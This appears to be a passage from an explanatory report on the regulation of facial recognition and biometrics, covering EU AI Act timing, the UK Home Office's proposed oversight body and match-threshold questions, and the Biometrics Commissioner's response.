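As first adopted, the Act applied these duties from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until 2 December 2027 at the latest for uses such as benefits. Which date applies depends on the outcome of that proposal, so agencies should check the Act's current text.

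The UK Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics, facial recognition* (2026), a response to a public consultation, proposes a statutory framework and an independent body with powers to monitor compliance and enforce standards. The Police Reform Bill would put this into law for England and Wales, according to EconoTimes' *UK Commissioner Backs Facial Recognition Rules, Seeks Oversight Details* (2026). The government had not yet presented the bill to Parliament in mid-November 2026.

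The new body would have more power to check thresholds than to set them. The Home Office announced that the body would advise on standards and could, in extreme cases, ask a court to stop a force from using the technology. The government, in consultation with the body, would write the code of practice that police must follow. Police technologies would also have to pass rigorous, independent tests for bias by age, gender and race. The Home Office did not say in the announcement who would choose the match threshold, or whether a force could lower it after the software had passed its tests.

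*UK sets rules for live facial recognition in immigration enforcement* (McConvey, 2026) reports that Immigration Enforcement has written its own rules for live facial recognition, which include accuracy thresholds.

William Webster, who oversees police use of biometrics as the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, welcomed the plans in his *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026). But he said they leave open who will judge whether each use of the technology is effective and acceptable, how national technical standards will emerge, and whether the new body will have enough money and expertise. He had also seen police forces use live facial recognition in different ways, and national standards could make their use more consistent.
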